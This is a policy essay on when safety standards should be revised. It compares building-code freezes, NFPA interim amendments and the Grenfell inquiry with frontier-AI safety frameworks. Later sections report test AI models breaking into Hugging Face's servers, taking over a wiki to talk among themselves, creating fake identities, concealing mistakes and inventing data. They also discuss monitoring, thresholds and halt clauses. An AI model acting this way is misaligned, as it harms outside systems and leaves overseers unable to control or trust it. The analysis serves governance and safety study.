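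North Carolina's 2018 building codes remain in force, and the 2024 codes will not replace them before March 2027, according to the Town of Cary's *NC Building Codes*. The 2024 codes should have taken effect in January 2025, but lawmakers postponed them twice. The second postponement delays the start until about a year after the State Fire Marshal issues a certificate, according to the North Carolina General Assembly's *H47* (2025). The North Carolina Office of the State Fire Marshal (2025) warned that it could not control the timetable, because the governor and legislature first had to appoint a new residential council. The code councils will also move to another department on 1 January 2027, according to Eastwood's *Changes To Affect Building Permit Fees In N.C* (2026). Builders who prefer the 2024 codes may already use them.

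### What opponents expect to lose

A freeze stops changes that would make building cheaper as well as those that would make it more expensive. SPUR and its co-signatories gave two recent examples: updates that cut the cost of all-electric backyard homes, and permission to use large engineered timbers as structural supports. Supporters of the bill replied that builders can always exceed the code. Builders can add more insulation than the code requires, but they can't use a method it doesn't allow. CalMatters reported an estimate that apartment blocks with one staircase instead of two could cost up to 13% less to build. The bill made an exception for that idea, but legislators could only make exceptions for savings they already knew about.

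Local agencies worry about hazards that differ from place to place. Len Materman, who heads a sea-level agency in San Mateo County, listed raised ground floors, water-resistant materials and protected doors and windows as measures that cities can no longer add. He told the San Mateo Daily Journal that the state is also pressing these cities to approve more housing. Jeremy Levine, a housing advocate in the county, answered that developers need predictability and that new apartments use less water and energy than older homes, even under the present code. His point about energy is a good one, but it doesn't address flooding.

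ASHRAE's *Opposition to AB 306* (2025), a joint letter from code officials, insurers, engineers and manufacturers, gives figures for the benefits of building codes. It cites a 2019 study by the National Institute of Building Sciences, which found that each dollar invested in California's codes saves up to $12 in earthquake losses, $8 in wildfire losses and $6 in flood losses. These losses include casualties, property damage and interrupted business. The letter also cites a 2020 nationwide study and a 2024 pilot study of fire, both by FEMA, the federal disaster agency. FEMA estimates that California's codes prevent $470 million a year in losses from earthquakes, fires and floods.

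### The average edition and the newest one

These are good reasons to have a modern code, but they don't show whether to update one that is already modern, because they concern the benefit of the whole code rather than what its newest edition adds.

Suppose a code goes through three editions, each adding $1,000 to the cost of a home. The first prevents $10,000 in losses, the second $1,500 and the third $500. The code returns $12,000 on $3,000, or four to one, even though the third edition costs more than it saves. The newest edition can also be the most valuable. If home batteries start fires in a way that no earlier edition covered, one new rule may be worth more than a decade of small improvements. The code could average four to one in either case.

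The builders' totals have the same weakness. California's building industry association told CalMatters that major code changes over 15 years had added between $51,000 and $117,000 to the cost of each single-family home. As much as $65,000 of that was for the water connection for fire sprinklers, which the state has required since 2011. A freeze would not remove that cost. Excluding it lowers the upper estimate to $52,000, or roughly $10,000 for each three-year edition. For apartments, an industry-sponsored national study attributed 11% of development costs to code changes since 2012, but it counted changes to the model codes, which California can still adopt under AB 130. CalMatters could not independently verify any of these estimates.

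Estimates for particular changes are closer to the point.

| Change | Estimated effect | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina's move to 2021 energy standards | Adds $20,400 per single-family home | Home builders' survey of eight builders |
| The same change | Adds $4,763 to $6,057, repaid by lower bills within a few years | Pacific Northwest National Laboratory |
| 2024 edition of the model residential code | Saves up to $2,200 per home | Home Innovation Research Labs, for the national home builders' association |
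| Stronger earthquake rules in Memphis | Adds less than 1% to construction cost and cuts expected losses by about half | Consultants to NIST |
| California's 2025 energy code | Saves $4.8 billion over 30 years, with benefits seven times the cost | California Energy Commission |

The federal laboratory's estimate for North Carolina deserves more weight than a survey of eight companies with a stake in the answer. The update would also have covered about a decade of changes, so the cost per edition was even lower. Even research for the builders' own association found that the 2024 model code could save money, though at most $2,200.

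The seven-to-one ratio for California's energy code counts against the claim of diminishing returns. The code may save home buyers more than it costs them even if new homes account for a small share of the state's emissions. However, the agency that wrote the code also projected the ratio, and the total includes shops and offices. *Impact Analysis 2025 Update to the California Energy Code* (Shadd, Athalye and colleagues, 2026) estimates savings from that one edition separately for houses, apartment buildings and other buildings. Similar accounts for every edition would answer the builders' complaint that nobody adds up the costs, provided someone outside the agency checked them.

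Opponents are wrong to treat the cost question as settled. CALBO told its members that every study had found no appreciable effect on the initial cost of housing. One study in the joint letter found that nearly 30 years of code changes raised purchase prices by about half a percentage point in areas prone to earthquakes or river floods. Takemura cites a 2015 study that found no statistically significant link between California's energy code and construction costs. But a study can miss a real effect when costs vary for many other reasons, and sale prices don't reflect costs that a builder or landowner has absorbed. These estimates also leave out the costs of redesign, retraining and delay, which are central to the case for stability. A planner told CalMatters that developers join "a mad rush" for permits before each new edition, so they evidently expect the new edition to raise their costs.

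The opponents' own figures suggest that skipping one energy update will do modest harm. The Building Decarbonization Coalition, which campaigned against the freeze, put the loss from the missed 2028 cycle at tens of millions of dollars in utility savings. At 100,000 homes a year, about 300,000 homes will miss the update, so even a $90 million loss would be $300 per home. The harm from a missing safety rule is concentrated on the few households whose homes flood or burn, and homes built without the rule will stand for decades.

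The case for stability is therefore strongest where a code is already strict, the technology is mature and the postponed changes don't concern safety. California's energy rules come close to meeting these conditions, but North Carolina's did not. Frontier AI is even further from meeting them. Its first safety frameworks date only from 2023, and AI systems would keep changing during a moratorium on changes to the rules. A house built in 2031 will have much the same hazards as one built in 2025. Over the same 68 months, the length of task that AI systems can complete would double more than eight times, even at the slower rate given earlier.

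### What a moratorium has to leave open

An exception for emergencies is necessary, but it covers too little. Under California's existing procedure, a state agency must make a formal finding of emergency, and the Building Standards Commission then has 30 days to act. Approval takes two-thirds of the members present or six votes, whichever is more. This procedure works better for sudden dangers than for well-documented hazards that aren't sudden, such as rising seas or a defect that a laboratory finds before anyone is hurt. A safer exception would depend on evidence, such as injury records, failed tests or an investigation of a collapsed structure, that a hazard exists and that the current code fails to control it.

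Vague exceptions can have the opposite problem and allow too many changes. One campaigner suggested to Takemura that the climate emergency might count as an emergency under AB 130, which would allow many of the changes the legislature meant to stop. The statute doesn't define "residential units" or "home hardening", and the commission published its interpretations only nine days before the moratorium began. The commission expects cities to include an emergency finding with an emergency rule, but the law also lets it rely on a city's own statement that an exception applies. A city should have to submit evidence along with that statement.

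Who can invoke an exception matters as much as how the exception is worded. California's State Fire Marshal can propose wildfire rules during the moratorium without showing an emergency, but no official can do the same for floods. For each serious hazard, an agency with relevant expertise should have that power. Engineers, researchers and residents should be able to send the agency evidence and get a written answer by a fixed date. Companies that gain from the freeze can also supply evidence, but they shouldn't decide whether an exception applies.

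During a moratorium, changes that cut costs or permit a new method need a separate route to approval, with evidence that they won't reduce safety. The Housing Affordability Institute points to a Minnesota study of single-staircase apartment buildings as a case where long-held assumptions didn't match the data. If a moratorium blocks changes based on findings like these, it preserves the unnecessary costs its supporters object to.

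An exception for a serious hazard must also override any protection for approved designs, or builders could keep repeating the hazard for ten years. Agencies also have to start drafting new rules before the moratorium ends. California's agencies can prepare residential rules now for 2032. In North Carolina, the bar on new energy rules expired in January 2026, but builders can follow the 2018 code until at least March 2027.

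## Revising after incidents: emergency amendments and disaster inquiries

An accident can reopen a safety standard years before its next scheduled revision. The main argument for using accidents as the trigger is that they provide better evidence. After an accident, a committee can examine physical damage or server logs instead of relying only on forecasts, laboratory tests and the word of companies with money at stake. Manufacturers also can no longer argue that a predicted fault will never occur once it has killed someone.

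An accident can also show which clause failed. If a house loses its roof in a storm, engineers can check whether the builder followed the code. If he did, the rule for fastening roofs is too weak, and the committee knows which paragraph to change. Otherwise, the town needs better inspectors, and a stricter rule would achieve little. Waiting for accidents also spares firms the cost of unnecessary revisions, which was the California builders' main complaint.

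### The Tentative Interim Amendment

The electrical code has a new edition every three years, and a faster procedure, the Tentative Interim Amendment, can change it between editions. NFPA's *Tentative Interim Amendment* (2019), which collects changes to the 2020 edition, explains that an amendment is tentative because it has not gone through the full process, and interim because it applies only until the next edition.

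Anyone can propose a tentative interim amendment (TIA). The NFPA's *Regulations Governing the Development of NFPA Standards* require the proposer to supply the new wording, the reasons for it and an explanation of why it can't wait. Two members of the responsible panel or of the Correlating Committee must agree that the NFPA should process the proposal, though they needn't support it. The NFPA then invites public comments. For three proposals to the 2026 National Electrical Code (NEC), the comment periods closed between 7 and 27 July 2026, according to EC&M's *Several New TIAs Proposed for the 2026 NEC*.

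The panel votes separately on whether the change has technical merit and whether it is an emergency. Each question needs three-quarters of the votes, whereas an ordinary change needs two-thirds. The Correlating Committee votes on whether the change fits the rest of the code and also on whether it is an emergency. The Standards Council then reads the votes and comments, hears any appeals and decides whether to issue the amendment, which normally takes effect 20 days later. The amendment automatically becomes a public input for the next edition, and the panels can then keep, alter or drop it.

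The NFPA defines an emergency broadly. A proposal qualifies if it deals with a previously unknown hazard, reduces a known one, or introduces a new method of protection. It also qualifies if it fixes a mistake in the code itself by correcting an error or omission, resolving a conflict between rules, or repairing harm to a product that the panels overlooked.

In practice, mistakes seem to account for most of the amendments. The table sorts eighteen of them by apparent cause: the first nine that the NFPA issued to the 2023 edition (NFPA, *Tentative Interim Amendment*, 2021), six later proposals to that edition (EC&M, *Six New TIAs Proposed for 2023 NEC*, 2025), and the three proposals to the 2026 edition.

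| Apparent cause | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with another part of the code or another standard | 4 | Wrong table headings; conflicting rules for charging electric vehicles |
| An omission or unclear scope in a single rule | 10 | No practical way to service emergency power equipment in large buildings; where to put the shutdown switch for solar panels |
| Where ground-fault protection must or must not go | 3 | Air conditioners; electricity supplies to docks |
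| A substantial change to protection against shock | 1 | Bonding of the ground around swimming pools |

EC&M gives the proposers' reasons only for the three amendments to the 2026 edition, and none of those reasons cites an accident. The causes of the other fifteen are inferred from their wording. Accidents may have prompted some of them, most likely the pool amendment. But the NFPA issued six of the first nine amendments to the 2023 edition before printing it, so accidents under that edition can't have prompted those six. One amendment to the 2020 edition reworked the arithmetic in an example about a shop's wiring.

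The procedure can also suspend a safety rule. The 2020 edition required ground-fault interrupters for outdoor outlets at homes, including those that supply air conditioners. In August 2021 an amendment postponed the rule until January 2023 for air conditioners with variable-speed compressors. A year later another amendment exempted all certified heating and cooling equipment from the 2023 edition's rule until September 2026. There was a reasonable case for both amendments, because this equipment can trip an interrupter when nothing is wrong. But a fast procedure is as useful for weakening rules as for strengthening them, and the three-quarters vote is the main protection against misuse.

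Even an emergency amendment can be slow to become binding. A state law that cites the 2023 edition by date does not necessarily cover an amendment issued a year later, so any delay in state adoption adds to the NFPA's 20 days.

### Florida after Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew struck the area south of Miami on 24 August 1992 and destroyed more than 25,000 homes in Dade County. Florida had no single building code. Hundreds of towns and counties chose and amended their own, and many enforced them badly. Dade County's code had a strong reputation, but Fronstin and Holtmann (1994) found in *The Determinants of Residential Property Damage Caused by Hurricane Andrew* that newer homes there suffered more damage than older ones, and blamed a gradual weakening of the code.

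The counties around Miami tightened their rules within about two years of the storm, but a statewide code took nine and a half years. The governor appointed a commission to study building codes in 1996, the legislature voted for a statewide code in 1998, and the Florida Building Code took effect on 1 March 2002.

After four hurricanes hit Florida in 2004, researchers could test the stronger rules. The Institute for Business & Home Safety, an insurer-funded research body, compared insurance claims in Charlotte County after Hurricane Charley. Homes built after the county adopted stricter wind standards in 1996 had claims 60% less often than older homes, and the average claim was 42% smaller. This comparison tests the county's own rules more than the statewide code that followed. It also doesn't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of age, since newer houses have newer roofs.

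Gurley and Masters (2011), in *Post-2004 Hurricane Field Survey of Residential Building Performance*, reduced the effect of house age by studying only homes built between 1994 and 2004. Homes built under the statewide code had less damage on average than those built just before it. Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018), in *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, used insured wind losses across Florida from 2001 to 2010. They estimated that the code cut losses by as much as 72% and saved several times what it added to building costs. The studies use different data and all find a benefit, so the code very probably works.

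Florida took nine years to adopt its new building code, so its success came from the code's quality. The electrical code went through three editions in that time. Meanwhile, most of Florida kept building homes under the old local rules, and those homes are still standing.

### Lakanal House and Grenfell Tower

England failed to learn from an earlier, smaller disaster. On 3 July 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a block of flats in south London, killed six people. It spread quickly through panels added beneath the windows during a refurbishment.

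In March 2013, after the inquests, the coroner Frances Kirkham wrote to Eric Pickles, the minister responsible for building regulations. She asked him to review Approved Document B, the official guidance on meeting the regulations' fire requirements. She wanted it to deal clearly with fire spreading over outside walls, in language that people in construction could understand. Pickles replied in May that he expected a new edition in 2016 or 2017.

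The latest full edition of Approved Document B, the government's guidance on fire safety in buildings in England, still dated from 2006 when fire spread up the cladding of Grenfell Tower in west London on 14 June 2017 and killed 72 people.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) found that Pickles's department had shown no urgency over the coroner's request, and that officials had not clearly explained to Pickles what it required. In 2001 the department had already received the results of a large-scale test in which cladding panels with a plastic core burned violently, but it neither published them nor tightened the guidance. Designers could still rely on a test of a panel's surface, which a panel with a thin aluminium skin could pass whatever its core was made of. The inquiry also blamed the government's campaign to cut regulation, under which even matters affecting the safety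 of life were "ignored, delayed or disregarded".

The Lakanal House fire met every condition that supporters of incident-triggered revision ask for. Six people had died, and the coroner, an independent official, had investigated and identified the guidance document and the subject it handled badly. But the law required the minister only to reply to her within 56 days, which he did. He had no duty to revise the guidance by any date, or to explain publicly why the work was late. By contrast, the government took 18 months after the Grenfell fire to ban combustible materials from the outer walls of new residential buildings above 18 metres, so technical difficulty can hardly explain the earlier delay.

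A five-year revision cycle would have helped as a backstop, because the guidance would have come up for revision in 2011 and again in 2016 without a minister having to decide that it was urgent. The department might still have left the cladding rule unchanged, but it would have had to do so in a published text, with the coroner's letter on file.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their hacking ability but had not instructed them to target Hugging Face.

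The first two dates in the table come from The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The dates from 17 to 21 July come from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices that models under test are reaching the open internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises another alert, and staff on call let the test continue |
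| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI agent, without knowing whose |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | An internal alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own models were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces new safeguards and a rewrite of its safety framework |
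| 26 August | OpenAI's technical report on the incident is out |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |

OpenAI's models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and accessed some private data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that they also broke into four other services, which the article does not name. Hugging Face went to the police before OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

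The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had a gap in its rules for models still in development. It required safeguards before release for a model that reached the "High" level of a dangerous ability, but required them during development only at the next level, "Critical". OpenAI had not yet placed any model at the Critical level, so the development requirement did not apply to the models that broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI was also not monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do.

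### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's 18 August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), said the company was acting because of the incident and early evidence that a different unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. According to Forlini, OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that most of the framework dated from 2023 and that models were now nearing the limits imagined at the time.

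The order of events suggests that the incident mattered more than OpenAI implied to reporters. OpenAI says that immediately after the incident it stopped the riskiest runs in its research clusters, those that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It did not reach its finding about Astra until 7 August. It is harder to tell whether the incident or the finding prompted the later measures.

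For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. According to Forlini, this was the first time the company had paused development over safety. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for runs that execute untrusted code, and it has designed its network controls so that a single breach should not give access to the internet.

For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and all tests that use tools. It previously focused on the work it considered riskiest and left out some runs that used tools. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as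 much computing power as the runs it covers.

OpenAI's written framework has changed far less than its practice. The company promised only to "evolve" the framework, and gave no date. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the company was still applying the existing text to Astra on 1 September. Later that month, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a training run is safe enough to continue. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a framework to codify these practices is still in progress.

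OpenAI appears not to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, three and a half months after announcing the rewrite. The posts listed in OpenAI's *Safety* from 7 October to 9 November include a revised Model Spec, the document on how its models should behave, and a new system for stopping AI workloads, but no new framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives a longer account of the company's methods but does not replace the framework. The similarly named Frontier Governance Framework came out on 28 May, before the break-in. It explains how OpenAI meets new legal requirements, and OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

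Changing practice before policy was sensible, because an isolated test environment protects people sooner than a better-worded policy. But the new rules exist mainly in announcements. OpenAI restarted its largest training run under requirements that were not yet in its framework, so it could relax them without issuing a new version that outsiders could compare with the old one. Outsiders also have reason to ask who is rewriting the framework, because the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

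### Whether a warning comes before the disaster

Using incidents as the trigger works only if small ones come before large ones and somebody reports them. A rough calculation shows how much depends on reporting. Suppose that a fraction p of serious incidents are catastrophic, and that people recognise and report a fraction r of the rest. The chance that at least one reported warning comes before the first catastrophe is

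r(1 − p) / (r(1 − p) + p).

If one serious incident in ten is catastrophic and people report every lesser one, the chance of a warning is 90%. If they report one in five, it falls to 64%, and if they report one in twenty, to 31%. If half of all serious incidents are catastrophic, the chance is only 50% even when people report every lesser one. The formula treats incidents as independent and interchangeable, which is optimistic, since a warning about one hazard may be of little use for another. It also counts a warning as soon as someone reports it, although Lakanal House shows that a reported warning can achieve little.

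AI systems have acted without permission in many lesser incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models broke into real systems during testing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. We have less reason to expect such warnings before someone uses AI to make a biological weapon, because a failed attempt may leave no trace and a successful one could kill a great many people. For that kind of risk, waiting for an incident before revising standards is a bad policy, even with perfect reporting.

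The reporting of lesser incidents has been poor. OpenAI's staff knew in late May, about seven weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure, that models were getting out. A month later, they judged that the test could go on. This was the kind of near miss that should prompt a review of a safety rule, but OpenAI treated it as a problem within a single test. The company has since conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

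Outsiders learned of other incidents even later. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a batch that OpenAI made public on 16 September, the earliest of which had happened the previous October. In another case, OpenAI's agents took over part of a German wiki and used it to communicate with each other. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, the public heard of it from Reuters, whose anonymous sources said OpenAI had known for weeks.

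OpenAI now has a voluntary procedure for such cases. Any employee can flag one, and the safety and alignment teams review it. The company aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, or twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations have no fixed limit, and legal or security obligations can delay publication. Employees can appeal to senior leaders if the reviewers overrule them. These targets are an improvement on eleven months. However, OpenAI still decides what counts as an incident, how long to investigate and whether to publish. Makers of medical devices, by contrast, must report serious harm to a regulator, and some AI laws have begun to impose similar duties.

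Publishing an incident also brings embarrassment and possible legal trouble, and having to revise its rules after every reported incident gives a company one more reason to report fewer. Making the duty to review depend on incidents anywhere in the industry can weaken that incentive. If Anthropic's disclosure obliges OpenAI to check its own framework, OpenAI gains less by staying silent about the same fault.

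### Fitting the rule to the last accident

People who revise a standard after a disaster tend to write rules against that disaster. Hurricane Andrew hit south-east Florida, and the first statewide building code was strictest there. The code required builders to protect windows from flying debris across much of the coast, but in the Panhandle, in the north-west, the requirement applied only within a mile of the shore. Lawmakers removed that limit only after Hurricane Ivan damaged the Panhandle in 2004.

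OpenAI's response shows some of the same tendency. The company built a new test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the break-in. The test measures whether a model will attack surrounding systems instead of doing the task it was given. Without the safeguards used in released products, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs simulating the original conditions, while Astra never did. OpenAI should have such a test, but passing it is evidence mainly about one kind of misbehaviour. Several of the incidents disclosed in September were of other kinds, such as models concealing mistakes and inventing missing data, which network isolation would not prevent. OpenAI's August measures did also include more training for honesty.

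Some security experts say basic computer security would have prevented many of these incidents. OpenAI partly agrees. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that models had improved faster than the company expected, but that it could also do some things better internally. If the experts are right, much of the remedy is to apply ordinary controls consistently, and rewriting the framework would help mainly by making those controls mandatory.

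Investigators can avoid writing too narrow a rule by identifying the decision that allowed the accident and asking what else it could have allowed. At OpenAI, that decision was to leave a model unmonitored because staff underestimated its capabilities. The new monitoring requirement still applies only to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it will not cover another model if OpenAI underestimates it and places it below that level.

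## Revising when AI capabilities cross a threshold

Developers can test what an AI model can do before they release it, and often before they finish training it. A rule tied to those tests can prompt a revision of the standard before anyone is harmed, while a rule tied to incidents can do so only after something has gone wrong. Early revision matters most for dangers that may not cause minor incidents before a serious one, such as help with biological weapons.

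Such a rule also adjusts to the pace of progress, which drafters who choose a fixed interval have to guess years ahead. Suppose a standard comes up for review whenever the length of task that AI systems can complete has quadrupled. If that length doubles every 8 months, reviews come every 16 months, and if it doubles every 4.7 months, they come about every nine. If progress stalls, there is no review, so no one spends time on a revision that changes in the technology don't require.

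### If-then commitments

The approach grew out of the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky set out in his Carnegie Endowment essay *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a dangerous capability, and to hold the model back if they aren't ready. One example is Anthropic's safety level for models that could help novices make weapons of mass destruction.

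Much of the appeal is political. Someone who expects such a model within two years and someone who thinks it will never exist can support the same promise, because it imposes little burden if the sceptic is right. The promise also gives engineers time to build the safeguards. Anthropic's September 2023 framework took this form, and most other developers' frameworks do too.

Like the sprinkler rule, an if-then commitment activates safeguards without changing the text. But a new ability may match none of the "ifs", and the drafters may have left a "then" vague because the safeguard did not exist yet. Keeping the text current therefore requires a separate commitment to review it.

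### When to test again

A threshold has no effect until someone checks whether a model has crossed it, so some frameworks also set rules for when to test. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a full assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. A model qualified if its effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods, had grown at least fourfold. It also qualified once six months' worth of later improvements had accumulated. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aimed in its *AI Safety Framework* (2024) to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold.

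| Developer | Capability trigger | Calendar trigger | Pace at which the capability trigger comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (former rule) | Fourfold growth in effective compute | Six months of accumulated improvements | Doubling faster than every three months |
| Naver | Sixfold gain in performance | Three months | Doubling faster than about every five weeks |

The last column is calculated from the other two. A sixfold gain is about 2.6 doublings, so reaching it in three months requires a doubling every five weeks. The faster estimate for task length was a doubling every 4.7 months. The comparison is rough because compute and task length are different quantities, but it suggests that the test would usually come due on schedule and the capability trigger would matter only after a sudden jump.

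Both companies needed calendar deadlines because they could not measure all of the progress. A developer knows how much computing power it used to train a model, but its engineers can later make the model more capable with further training, better prompts or software that lets it use tools, and the compute figure may hardly change. Anthropic wrote in its policy that it counted these improvements in months because it had no more precise way to estimate them. Naver treated computing power as an indicator of performance, so its sixfold trigger could miss the same gains. A deadline limits how much progress a developer can miss. At the faster rate, task length grows by a factor of about 1.6 in three months and 2.4 in six.

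Both rules require a company to reassess the model, but neither requires it to revise its framework, however many assessments it carries out.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest test so far of a capability threshold. The company's Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical levels for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without a person guiding it, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can, again without guidance, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

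According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, early results meant the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) confirms that no earlier model had received this rating.

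OpenAI based the finding on two tests and on assessments led by human experts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On that test, Astra did far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

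The August warning and the September finding triggered safeguards. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. It also delayed the release and trained Astra to refuse more requests. In tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. Axios reported that the safeguards might stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

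All of this could happen under OpenAI's existing framework, which already covered Critical models during development. That is a success for the if-then approach, because the company had defined the threshold more than a year before a model reached it and acted on a test result instead of waiting for Astra to attack someone.

The finding also exposed gaps in the text. The framework describes security controls and protections against misuse for High models, but for Critical ones it requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold but left most of the response to it for later. A default halt is a good way to handle missing safeguards because it gives the developer a strong reason to finish the text. But the halt clause didn't require OpenAI to add its new safeguards to the framework, and the company has described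 them only in announcements.

It is also unclear when the halt should have begun. During the 25 days between the warning and the finding, OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. Whether that complied with the halt clause depends on whether failing to rule out the Critical level counts as reaching it. A clearer clause would start the halt at the warning and end it when the company publishes the missing standard.

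The framework also has no hacking threshold above Critical, so later models could become much more dangerous than Astra without triggering anything new. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were not rated Critical, so either the existing thresholds were too high or the company had applied them too leniently. If OpenAI had been required to review the framework whenever a model came close to the top level, it would have had to start considering all of these questions by 7 August, with a deadline for answering them.

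### A limit based on perplexity

Thresholds like Astra's cover dangers that someone has already named. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more general measure that could warn of abilities nobody has thought to test for. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, when it learns to predict text, so developers should track and compare how well their models predict.

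Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that after "I", a model gives "really" a probability of 1/8, then "like" 1/2 and "chocolate" 1/4. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39, and their average, 1.39, is the log-perplexity. The perplexity is e raised to that power, or 4, which means that its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same words probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2, for a log-perplexity of 0.92 and a perplexity of about 2.5.

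OpenAI published log-perplexity scores for its own models on text and code kept out of their training. The levels and abilities in the table come from Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column converts each score into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities OpenAI reports |
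|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

The model behind the first ChatGPT and one that solves open mathematical problems are about ten percentage points apart, so a limit set on this scale would need very careful measurement.

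Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, based on "perplexity and other measurements", and on a safety milestone. They would not train a model past the limit until they had met the milestone. Then they would set a new limit and milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He had warned in September that such monitoring was becoming less reliable, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*.

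An if-then commitment lets development continue as long as the safeguards keep up. Here the developers would have to stop at an agreed point and revise their agreement before continuing, so the companies in the greatest hurry would have the most reason both to finish the revision and to accept a weak milestone.

Pachocki acknowledges that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score on this measure. He expects transformative new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them today. He also thinks a full acceleration in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and he doubts that AI will help safety research enough to match it.

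Pachocki's proposal does not yet specify a first limit or a starting date, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. In a later post, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that the first safety check should concern how well people can monitor a model, but they also left the threshold open, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

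### Objections to perplexity

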